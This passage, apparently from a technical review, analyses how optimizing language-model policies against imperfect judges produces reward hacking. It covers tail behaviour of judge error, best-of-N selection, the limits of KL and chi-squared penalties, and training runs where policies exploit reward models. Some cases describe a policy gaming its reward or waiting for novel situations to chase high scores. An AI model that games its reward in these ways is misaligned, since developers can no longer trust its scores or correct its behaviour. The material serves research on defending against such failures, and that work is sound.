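- **Quality below −h.** Such outputs were already rare, and they need even more error to pass.
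- **Quality between h and t − h.** Here both quality and error have to be unusually large, which is much less likely than one big jump.
- **Quality above t − h.** These outputs could pass nearly on quality alone, but V's lighter tail makes them too rare to affect the average.

Almost everything that passes is in the first group, where the mix of good and bad is the same as before selection. Kwa and colleagues find a similar division between light and heavy tails when a KL penalty limits the optimization.

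### The exponential borderline

Exponential error meets the conditions of neither theorem. It isn't subexponential, and the ratio in Theorem 6 stays constant instead of going to zero. It is still light-tailed, so light tails alone don't guarantee unlimited improvement under a threshold.

If the error X is exponential with rate λ, an output that is one unit better is $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely to pass, however high the threshold. Selection therefore multiplies the density of quality V by $e^{\lambda v}$, and raising the threshold further doesn't change this. For example, if V is standard normal and X has a standard deviation of 3, then λ is 1/3. Multiplying exp(−v²/2) by exp(v/3) shifts the bell curve to a mean of 1/3, and average quality rises no further. With normal error of the same standard deviation, the developer would exceed that average by keeping the top 35 percent of outputs.

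El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the plateau by noting that the exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that errors above a given value exceed it by the same average amount, whatever the value. Among outputs that pass a high threshold, good and bad ones therefore overshoot it by the same amount on average, so the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero.

The overshoot also explains why power-law error produces a negative correlation. If the tail falls like x⁻³, an error that exceeds x is on average 1.5x. At a threshold of 10, an output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its average score when it passes is 15. An output of quality 1 needs an error of only 9, and its average score is 14.5. Better outputs pass more often, but they score lower on average when they do.

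Average quality plateaus only if quality, V, has a lighter tail than error, X. If both are exponential, with rate 1 for quality and ½ for error, average quality rises from 1 before selection to a plateau of 2. If the rates are equal, quality makes up half of a high score on average, so average quality grows without limit as the score rises.

### Answers with a maximum quality

Quality often has a ceiling, since an answer can't be better than correct. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a theorem for this case that covers all three kinds of error. They look at the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, and call its limit for very large errors λ. This is the price, in nats, of explaining a high score with one more unit of error instead of one more unit of quality. At the very top of the ranking, average quality then approaches

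$$\frac{E[V e^{\lambda V}]}{E[e^{\lambda V}]}.$$

If the error is normal, λ is infinite and average quality approaches its maximum. If it is Laplace, which decays exponentially in both directions, λ is positive and finite, and average quality levels off between its mean and its maximum. If it is Student-t, Pareto or log-normal, λ is zero and average quality returns to its mean.

If a policy answers correctly 20 percent of the time, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 4. The judge's score is V, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a Laplace error with scale 0.5, whose density is proportional to exp(−2|x|). For any s of 1 or higher, an answer that scores s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The smaller error is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so the odds of a right answer become 7.4 to 4, a 65 percent chance, whether the score is 1, 5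 or 50.

With Student-t error, the factor is no longer 7.4 and shrinks toward 1 at high scores. Suppose the error has 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as the Laplace error, 0.71. At a score of 2, the factor is 9 and the answer has a 69 percent chance of being right. These fall to about 1.5 and 28 percent at a score of 10, and to 1.04 and 21 percent at a score of 100. With normal error, the factor grows without limit, and the answer is already 97 percent likely to be right at a score of 3.

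The next table applies best-of-N to these three judges, which all have an error with a standard deviation of 0.71.

| | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge AUC | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy, one sample | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best of 20 | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| Best of 1,000 | 97% | 65% | 38% |
| Best of 10,000 | 99% | 65% | 27% |
| Best of 1,000,000 | over 99% | 65% | 21% |

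The judge with Student-t error has the highest AUC, so it is the best of the three at telling a random right answer from a random wrong one. For a given standard deviation, a heavy-tailed distribution has most of its errors close to zero. At N = 20, close to its turning point, this judge also does better than the Laplace judge, but by N = 1,000 it is the worst of the three by a wide margin. Gui and colleagues point out that, in general, average measures such as AUC can't be used to determine which of the three regimes a judge is in.

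The regimes also set in at different speeds. The plateau arrives quickly, with more than 99 percent of best-of-32 selections in this example already scoring above 1. Heavy-tailed error takes longer to undo the gains, and the remaining gain shrinks roughly like N^(−1/ν) for ν degrees of freedom. With normal error, the gap to perfect accuracy shrinks more slowly than any negative power of N.

This example applies only if the judge's score can go above 1 and below 0. A judge confined to that range can only underrate right answers and overrate wrong ones, so its error can't be independent of quality unless the error is zero. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so squashing them into a narrow range with an increasing function doesn't change which answer it picks. Doing this to the Student-t judge's scores would remove the huge errors but leave accuracy at 38 percent for N = 1,000.

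### When quality falls on the way

The limit doesn't determine whether quality falls along the way. Gui and colleagues show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace error, quality never falls as N increases, whatever the distribution of V. They also show that if it isn't concave, quality falls at some point for at least one mix of two quality levels.

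When error is heavy-tailed and quality has a ceiling, any gain from selection is eventually lost, because average quality returns to its starting level as N grows. Gui and colleagues calculated the turning point for a policy that is right half the time and a judge with Student-t error. It was N = 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3 and between 22 and 24 for 5. Tripling the size of the error hardly changed it. In this calculation, the shape of the tail determines the turning point, and the size of the error mainly affects how much quality can improve before then.

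Average quality may rise more than once. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated it numerically for log-normal error and found that it rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They warned that the calculation might be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, average quality must eventually return to its starting value, because Theorem 5 applies to log-normal error.

A small amount of heavy-tailed error is enough to return best-of-N accuracy to that of a single random answer. Suppose a judge's error is normal except on 1 in 10,000 outputs, where it comes from a Student-t distribution. For N up to 100, this contamination changes accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a test at that scale would probably miss it. As N grows, however, the top-ranked output is increasingly likely to be one with a heavy-tailed error, and accuracy falls back to the single-answer level. Gui and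 colleagues conclude that no best-of-N curve up to a given N can rule out a later decline. For the same reason, the limits in these theorems are of little use to a developer who will never draw more than a hundred samples.

### Simulations

The theorems describe limits, so both groups also ran simulations with realistic amounts of search. Kwa and colleagues drew quality and error independently and applied best-of-N for N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. In most settings, quality had twice the standard deviation of error, which gives a correlation of about 0.89 between score and quality, a good result for a judge by the usual standards.

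Quality rose throughout when the error was normally distributed. They also tried log-normal error and Student-t error with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, each with two distributions of quality. In five of these six cases, quality peaked at an N of around 100 or 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, error had 5 degrees of freedom and quality had 10, so their tails were more alike, and quality peaked at an N of around 100,000. Quality never rose noticeably above its starting level when error came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite.

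Gui and colleagues varied the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, with quality spread evenly over a fixed range and N up to 512. Student-t error with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom made quality decline at every correlation, while normal and Laplace error never did. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. Heavy-tailed error can therefore be harmless over any range of N that a developer would use.

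For a given kind of tail, a higher correlation between judge score and quality delayed the decline in quality and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. For Student-t error with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32 and shrank the later drop from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

### When quality is heavy-tailed too

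Some kinds of quality have no ceiling and vary enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent's profits, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. The one-big-jump argument then applies to quality as well as error. If quality V has a sufficiently heavier tail than error X, Theorem 5 holds with their roles exchanged: the average error returns to its starting value, and high scores come almost entirely from quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when error and quality both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top outputs goes to 1, which is the best outcome in the model.

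When error has a heavier tail than quality, most outputs that pass a high threshold do so because of error, but their average quality can still grow without limit as the threshold rises. Suppose error has a tail like t⁻³ and quality has a tail like t^(−3.5). At a threshold of 10,000, about 1 in 100 of the outputs that pass do so because of quality. Those outputs have a quality above 10,000, so they add at least 100 to the average, even though a typical selected output is no better than before selection. If quality's tail is like t^(−4.5) instead, only about 1 in a million pass because of quality, and they add about 0.01. This is why Theorem 5 requires V's tail to be lighter by more than a factor of t.

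### What independent error cannot do

As noted earlier, selecting outputs above a score threshold can't lower average quality when judge error is independent of quality. The same is true of best-of-N and the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both multiply each output's probability by a factor that increases with its score, and any such rule is a weighted mixture of thresholds. So the guarantee holds at every level of optimization.

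Even when judge error is independent of quality, outputs within a narrow band of scores can be worse than average. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, where the error is +10 or −10, an output that scores 7 almost certainly has a quality of −3. But the average quality of all outputs that score 7 or more is at least as high as the overall average.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the starting mean "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that an AI company might even read the theorems as proof that optimization does no harm. The post's authors replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one skill while learning another, and that it would be a bad outcome for a developer if alignment training left its model no better aligned than before. This reply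 seems right as far as it goes, but the objection does identify a real limit of the theoretical model, which predicts a return to the starting mean rather than anything worse. The authors thought extremal failure was more important overall, and chose independent error to show that optimization can fail even without extremal failure.

If a judge's top-scoring outputs are worse than the policy's average output, the judge's error must depend on quality, no matter how heavy the error's tail is. Gui and colleagues found several reward models like this on coding problems.

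## What a penalty for straying from the starting policy can and cannot do

The standard defence against judge error in reinforcement learning is the KL penalty, which subtracts β from the reward for every nat the policy moves away from its starting point. A reward model learns from outputs much like those of the starting policy, so its scores should be most reliable for a policy that stays close to that one.

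*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) gives a second reason for the penalty. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs and lose its variety. With it, the ideal policy is the result of applying Bayes' rule with the starting policy as the prior and the score as evidence in an output's favour. A smaller β then means that the developer trusts the judge more. At β = 2, two extra points of score multiply an output's odds by e, or about 2.7, whether those points reflect quality or the judge's error.

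The penalty is good at keeping rare outputs from becoming common. If the starting policy produces some kind of output once in a million times, a policy that produces it half the time has a divergence of at least 6.2 nats. But a policy can produce it once in a thousand times, a thousandfold increase, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. The increase is harmless unless the judge's scores for such outputs are enormous.

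### High scores at almost no cost

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Relative probabilities on each side of the threshold stay the same. The favoured outputs all score more than t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is at most

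$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F_U(t)},$$

where $\bar F_U$ is the tail of the score. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and let c = 10. Scores above t then average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15.

| Threshold t | Outputs above t, starting policy | Outputs above t, new policy | Gain in average score | KL cost in nats |
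|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, a developer who read a few thousand of the new policy's outputs would probably see nothing unusual.

Normally distributed scores cannot rise this much with so little divergence. If their standard deviation is σ, a divergence of D nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2D). With the same standard deviation as in the example, about 0.87, a divergence of 0.15 nats would raise the average by less than half a point, and a gain of 15 points would require at least 150 nats. Theorem 2 generalizes this to any light-tailed quantity. A limit on KL also limits the quantity's average, and any gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

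Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A language model builds its output by appending tokens, and the judge scores only the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to a policy that picks each token with its probability under the reweighted distribution, given the tokens before it.

Combining these results, the corollary shows that if quality V is light-tailed but error makes the score U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average score goes to infinity while their KL goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their average quality ends up no higher than the starting policy's. This holds even if error depends on quality. The corollary doesn't limit how far quality can fall, because a light tail in this sense restricts only high values. If the outputs that score above t in the example were as low in quality as they are high in score, average quality would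 fall by about 15, again with almost no KL.

### When the penalty does work

The picture is much better if error is independent of quality and its tail is light enough. If f and g are the starting densities of quality and error, the ideal policy's weighting by $e^{U/\beta}$ makes the new joint density proportional to

$$f(v)\,g(x)\,e^{(v+x)/\beta} = \big[f(v)\,e^{v/\beta}\big]\,\big[g(x)\,e^{x/\beta}\big].$$

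The two factors separate, so the distribution of quality is the same as a perfect judge would produce at the same β. As the penalty weakens, average quality rises towards the maximum possible quality, or without limit if there is no maximum. Theorem 4 covers the case without a maximum.

For the judge in the previous section, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and error is normally distributed with standard deviation 3. At β = 1, optimization raises average quality by 1 and average error by 9, with a divergence of 5 nats from the starting policy. A perfect judge would produce the same gain in quality with a divergence of half a nat. Nine tenths of the divergence therefore goes to raising error, but the noise doesn't lower quality at a given β.

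This derivation requires $E[e^{V/\beta}]$ and $E[e^{X/\beta}]$ to be finite for every β > 0, which a light tail doesn't guarantee. If the error is exponential with a standard deviation of 3, the objective has no maximum when β ≤ 3, so no optimal policy exists. As β falls towards 3 from above, the optimal policy's average error goes to infinity, while its average quality approaches 1/3, the same plateau that a high threshold reaches.

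Theorem 4 as printed also omits the assumption that quality and error are independent, although the paper's discussion states that it is needed. For example, if quality V is normal and the error is always −2V, the score is −V. All the printed conditions hold, but optimizing the score lowers quality without limit.

### Whether training would find the bad policies

Theorem 1 proves that bad policies exist but does not show that training finds them. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think the score and KL are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow quality to grow too.

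A policy also has to produce an extreme output before training can reinforce it. In the example, a million outputs from the starting policy would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a score above 1,000, and a developer could easily spot such a score in the training logs. But training might reach scores that high in stages. The starting policy scores above 100 about once in a million outputs, and a policy that learned to do so more often might then produce similar outputs that score even higher.

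Kwa and colleagues still expect trouble in several common set-ups. Some developers adjust β during training to hold KL near a target, which amounts to a fixed budget. In the example, moving probability to scores above 1,000 gains about 100 points per nat, and moving it to scores above a million gains about 50,000. Real improvements in quality can't match that rate. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust its quality, how often it exploits the judge and how severely. Once the average score is large, giving up quality for more severe exploitation loses very little score, so they think average quality would probably end up near its starting level. This is a plausible account of what the objective favours, but it hasn't been proved as a result about training.

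Another risky set-up applies a bounded function to the average score instead of to each output's score. Raising the average beyond some point then adds little to the objective, so the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence from the starting policy, which leaves quality where it started. A very high average score may also be a bad sign in itself, if error and quality compete for the same limited resources.

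Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested training on reward scores with artificially heavy tails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold judge. Before training, they raised each score's magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which stretches the tail without changing the order of the scores. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. This divergence was clear only with the stretched scores. It's hard to attribute it to the tail alone, because stretching also changes the size of the scores (the 8th power turns 2 into 256), and the penalty's weight, β, was 1 in every run. A larger β might have prevented the collapse.

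### Bounded and clipped scores

If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average can't rise by more than 1, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Developers can also clip scores by treating any score above a cap as equal to the cap. Clipping can greatly change the KL-penalized policy, which, unlike best-of-N, depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

With a cap on scores, as the penalty weight β goes to zero, the ideal policy approaches choosing only among outputs that reach the cap, in the same proportions as the starting policy. Clipping therefore works like a threshold that the developer sets in advance. In the earlier example, where the policy is right 20 percent of the time and the judge has Student-t error, accuracy in this limit is 73 percent with a cap of 1, 58 percent with a cap of 2 and only 26 percent with a cap of 10. A cap helps most when it is low enough to clip the scores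 that error dominates.

Clipping has a drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that their stock-trading agent would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the ideal KL-penalized policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. On any one question, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones therefore never changes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as a baseline. Suppose the starting policy is right 20 percent of the time and the judge accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises towards 71 percent and never falls.

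Actual training can differ a lot from this. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a judge that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Wrong answers made up about 13 percent of accepted answers at the start. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with large differences between runs. With three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer that earns reward on many problems becomes more likely on all of them.

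A KL penalty can't reliably correct for a judge's errors, because it limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Suppose the judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones. If the right answers were wrong and the wrong ones right, the judge's verdicts and the whole training record would look the same. An adjustment that made wrong answers rarer in the original case would therefore make right answers rarer in the reversed one. So no method that relies only on the verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

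In practice, the penalty can still make a large difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares training runs on grade-school mathematics with a judge that saw the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. The accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent without the penalty and rose to 55.5 percent with it. The penalty helped a smaller policy much less, which reached 24 percent with it and 21 percent without it. When a program checked the answers instead, the smaller policy reached only 44 percent with the penalty, compared with 52 percent without it. Several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty for tasks where a program can check the answers.

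### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

Because KL averages a logarithm, it charges little for a huge increase in something rare. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] - 1.$$

In the example with t = 1,000, outputs above the threshold become ten million times as likely. They add 0.16 to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence, and the chi-squared term grows with t. As long as the score has finite variance, its average can rise by at most $\sigma_U\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

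Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergences, a wider family in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ². For an order α above 1, their solution requires the score to have a finite moment of order α/(α−1), so higher orders tolerate heavier tails. At order 2, the ideal policy drops all outputs that score below a cut-off and weights the rest by how far they exceed it. In their runs with stretched scores, gold scores at orders 2 to 10 typically rose and then levelled off. They also trained a policy to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that needn't make sense. The same happened there at orders 2 and 4, but under KL the gold score rose and then fell.

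Limiting the average score doesn't guarantee quality. As the budget loosens, the cut-off rises and higher-quality outputs gain less of an advantage. Suppose the judge's error is independent of quality and has a tail like t⁻³. An output that needs an error of 19 to reach the cut-off then gets only 11 percent more weight than one that needs 20, and at 99 and 100 the difference is 2 percent. If quality has an upper limit, its average therefore returns to the starting level, as it does under a high threshold. The chi-squared penalty stops a policy from reaching a very high average score while staying close to the starting policy, but setting it too low still lets average quality fall back.

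Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on quality itself. If score and quality have correlation r among the starting policy's outputs, then

$$\frac{E_\pi[V]-E_{\pi_0}[V]}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{E_\pi[U]-E_{\pi_0}[U]}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The bound holds because, when score and quality are both measured in standard deviations, the score equals r times the quality plus a remainder of variance 1 − r². The average of this remainder can rise by at most the square-root term, so any further gain in score has to come from quality. The bound does not assume independence, but at r = 0.8 it guarantees an improvement in quality only if the policy achieves more than 60 percent of the largest score gain possible for its divergence. At r = 0.5, the threshold is 87 percent.

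For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes from the starting policy in how often the agent reaches each situation, called its occupancy measure. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step ended up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual actions failed to improve on the starting policy, while occupancy penalties came close to training on the true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, action and occupancy penalties are the same. The chatbot's true reward, as scored by a larger reward model, started at 16.4 and fell to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty, so the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. The strength of each penalty was chosen to maximize true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally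 know.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their bound becomes positive at the same point as the earlier one but is higher beyond it. With r = 0.8, a χ² of 1 and the largest possible score gain, it guarantees an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited situations that the starting policy never reaches, where the penalty should be infinite. That method estimates the divergence with a second neural network, which had received too little training to be accurate. Training it longer reduced the problem.

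Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients during training instead of distance from the starting policy, on the theory that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks of the score. In the runs with the 1-to-5 judge, it raised the larger policy's accuracy to 67.8 percent and the smaller one's to 41 percent, well above the KL results. It does not protect against exploits that lie on broad peaks.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the other penalties need a reasonably good starting policy or score to get near the best true reward, and that weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit the score's mistakes again. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that remains even if scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the starting policy is an idealized predictor of what trusted people would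 do. In a situation unlike any before, it still gives some probability to simple behaviour that those people would never choose. A policy can therefore wait for a new kind of event and then pursue a near-maximal score. The KL divergence this requires grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

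## When judge error depends on the answer

Two of the reassuring results so far assume that a judge's error X is independent of quality V. Under that assumption, selection can't push average quality below its starting level, and if the error is also normal, more search always helps. Both results can fail when the judge makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones, even if the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality.

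### Wider errors on worse answers

Suppose again that a policy answers correctly 20 percent of the time. The score is V plus a normally distributed error, where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error now has a standard deviation of 0.75 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. This judge looks decent, with an AUC of 0.79. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, both for this judge and for one whose error has a standard deviation of 1 on every answer.

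| Score | Same spread for all answers | Wider spread for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 35% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 89% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% |
| 6 | 98% | 0.5% |

To score 5, a right answer needs an error of 4, which is 5.3 standard deviations for right answers. A wrong answer needs a larger error, 5, but that error is less unusual because it is only 5 standard deviations for wrong answers.

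Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call "scale beats shift". Let σ(v) be the standard deviation of the error for answers of quality v. Apart from terms that don't involve the score u, the logarithm of the chance that such an answer scores u is

$$-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma(v)^2} + \frac{u\,v}{\sigma(v)^2}.$$

The first term grows with the square of the score and depends on quality only through σ. The second term depends on quality directly but grows only linearly with the score. At extreme scores, the first term therefore determines which answers are selected. If quality lies in a fixed range and σ is a continuous function of quality with a single maximum, average quality under best-of-N approaches the quality level where σ is largest as N grows. If that level is below the policy's average, best-of-N with a large enough N gives lower average quality than picking an answer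 at random.

The error could have this form if it were a normally distributed percentage of the true quality. If quality runs from −3 to 2, the errors are spread most widely at −3, and best-of-N approaches the worst possible answer as N grows.

Gui and colleagues also ran their simulation with this kind of error, making it more than seven times as wide at one end of the quality range as at the other. When the best answers had the wider errors, quality was still rising at N = 512 for all six correlations between score and quality that they tried. When the worst answers had the wider errors, quality peaked and then fell in four of the six. The largest fall was 1.9 standard deviations and left best-of-N below random choice. In one of the failing cases, the judge still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

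### A race between two groups of answers

When every answer is right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) states the problem this way and notes that on hard questions the policy produces fewer right answers and the judge is less likely to tell them apart from wrong ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) start from the same condition to work out what happens as N grows.

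Their main example gives each group its own normal distribution of scores. Right answers have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. For small N the means matter most, but the term with σ keeps growing, so the group with the wider spread eventually wins. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the two maxima are level when

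$$\mu_r + \sigma_r\sqrt{2\log N} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

Writing Δμ for $\mu_r - \mu_w$ and Δσ for $\sigma_w - \sigma_r$, this gives $\sqrt{2\log N} = \Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma$, and so

$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\mu^2}{2\,\Delta\sigma^2}\right).$$

| Advantage of right answers in mean score, Δμ | Extra spread of wrong answers, Δσ | N* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3,000 |
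| 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The formula is very sensitive to its inputs because it squares the ratio of two differences and then exponentiates. If a developer measured Δσ as 0.25, plus or minus 10 percent, N* could be anywhere from about 740 to about 19,000. A small spread difference may therefore never matter in practice, while one a few times larger would cause problems at very small N.

N* also may not be the best amount of search. It marks roughly where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one, and ignores how many answers of each kind there are. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, it agreed well with the observed optimum. But in the example above, where Δμ is 1 and Δσ is 0.25, accuracy peaks at 49 percent near N = 45 and falls to 35 percent by the N* of about 3,000. It drops to 17 percent at N = 100,000, below the 20 percent of a single random answer, and to 8 percent at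 a million.

### Four patterns

What happens between N = 1 and N = 2 depends only on the judge's AUC. If p is the share of right answers, the second sample raises accuracy by

$$p\,(1-p)\,(2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1).$$

In the example, this raises accuracy from 20 to 29 percent. The eventual outcome depends only on which group has the stronger upper tail. Yano and colleagues combine the two conditions into four typical patterns.

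| | Right answers have the stronger upper tail | Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| AUC above ½ | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| AUC below ½ | Accuracy falls at first, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0 |

A developer who tests a judge on pairs of answers learns which row it is in, but not which column.

The same reasoning applies to scores that aren't normally distributed. For smooth distributions without a maximum score, Gui and colleagues rank the factors that determine whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores. The group whose tail has the heavier shape dominates. If the shapes are alike, the group with the wider spread does, and if the spreads are also equal, the group with the higher mean does. Heavy-tailed scores are therefore not always a bad sign, because accuracy goes to 100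 percent if right answers have the heavier tail.

Even then, the failure rate can fall slowly as N grows. With a perfect judge, best-of-N fails only if all N answers are wrong, so the failure rate shrinks exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that if scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation r times as large for right answers as for wrong ones, the failure rate shrinks roughly like $N^{-(r^2-1)}$. For r = 1.25, that is $N^{-0.56}$.

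A KL penalty doesn't change the direction of the race. With normal scores in each group, the ideal policy's weighting by $e^{U/\beta}$ multiplies the odds of a right answer by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\mu}{\beta} - \frac{\sigma_w^2 - \sigma_r^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

As the penalty weakens, the second term overtakes the first. Accuracy in the example rises to 44 percent at β = 0.44, then falls back to 20 percent by β = 0.22. At β = 0.1, about 2 answers in a million are right. If the error is instead independent and normal, weakening the penalty always helps.

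Yano and colleagues turned their formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. After at least 32 answers to a question, the rule fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. It then stops if the other curve is wider and N has passed the estimated N*. With one eight-billion-parameter judge and a budget of 8,192 answers, the rule used about a third fewer samples and raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.3 to 35.0 percent. On the problems where extra search did harm, it raised accuracy from 5.7 to 11.6 percent. The rule needs no answer key, but it can fail when wrong answers have the higher average score, as they did in 11 percent of cases.

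### Why jointly normal errors cannot cause a reversal

Dependence alone isn't enough to make quality rise and then fall. In the jointly normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed, average quality stays proportional to the score at high thresholds, because joint normality allows only one kind of dependence. If V has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then

$$X = \frac{c}{a}\,V + \text{noise},$$

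where the noise is normal, independent of V and equally wide at every level of quality. The score is therefore $(1 + c/a)V$ plus independent noise. The error shifts with quality, but its spread doesn't change, so bad answers have no advantage at extreme scores.

If 1 + c/a is positive, more search always helps. If it is negative, higher scores mean lower quality from the first comparison, and more search always hurts. This happens only when error falls by more than one point for each point that quality rises, which is possible only if error varies more than quality.

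Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance is good for average quality above a given threshold. This is true for a fixed score, but it reverses when a fixed fraction of outputs is selected. Let a = 1 and b = 0.5. At high scores, each extra point of score brings 0.78 points of quality if c is −0.3 and 0.62 if c is 0.3. However, the positive covariance spreads the scores out more, so the same threshold keeps more outputs. Among the top 1 percent, average quality is about 2.0 with the negative covariance and 2.4 with the positive one. The positive covariance does better here because the error tends to exaggerate real differences in quality, which makes them easier to detect despite the noise.

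### A lighter tail that looks worse

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the error depends on quality and has a heavy tail. Quality V is exponential with mean 1. To generate the error, they draw a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1/V, add 1, and raise the result to the power 1/α. (Their scale factor is set to 1 here.) When V is 0.01, the number drawn averages 100, so the worst answers tend to get the largest errors. Over all answers, the error exceeds x with probability $x^{-\alpha}$, a Pareto tail.

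If this error were independent of quality, average quality above a high threshold t would return to its starting value of 1. Here it is approximately $t^{-\alpha}$, which goes to 0, the worst possible value, as t grows. A larger α makes the tail lighter, though still heavy by the usual definition, and makes average quality fall faster. At t = 10, average quality is about 0.01 for α = 2 and about 0.001 for α = 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the harm gets worse as the tail gets lighter.

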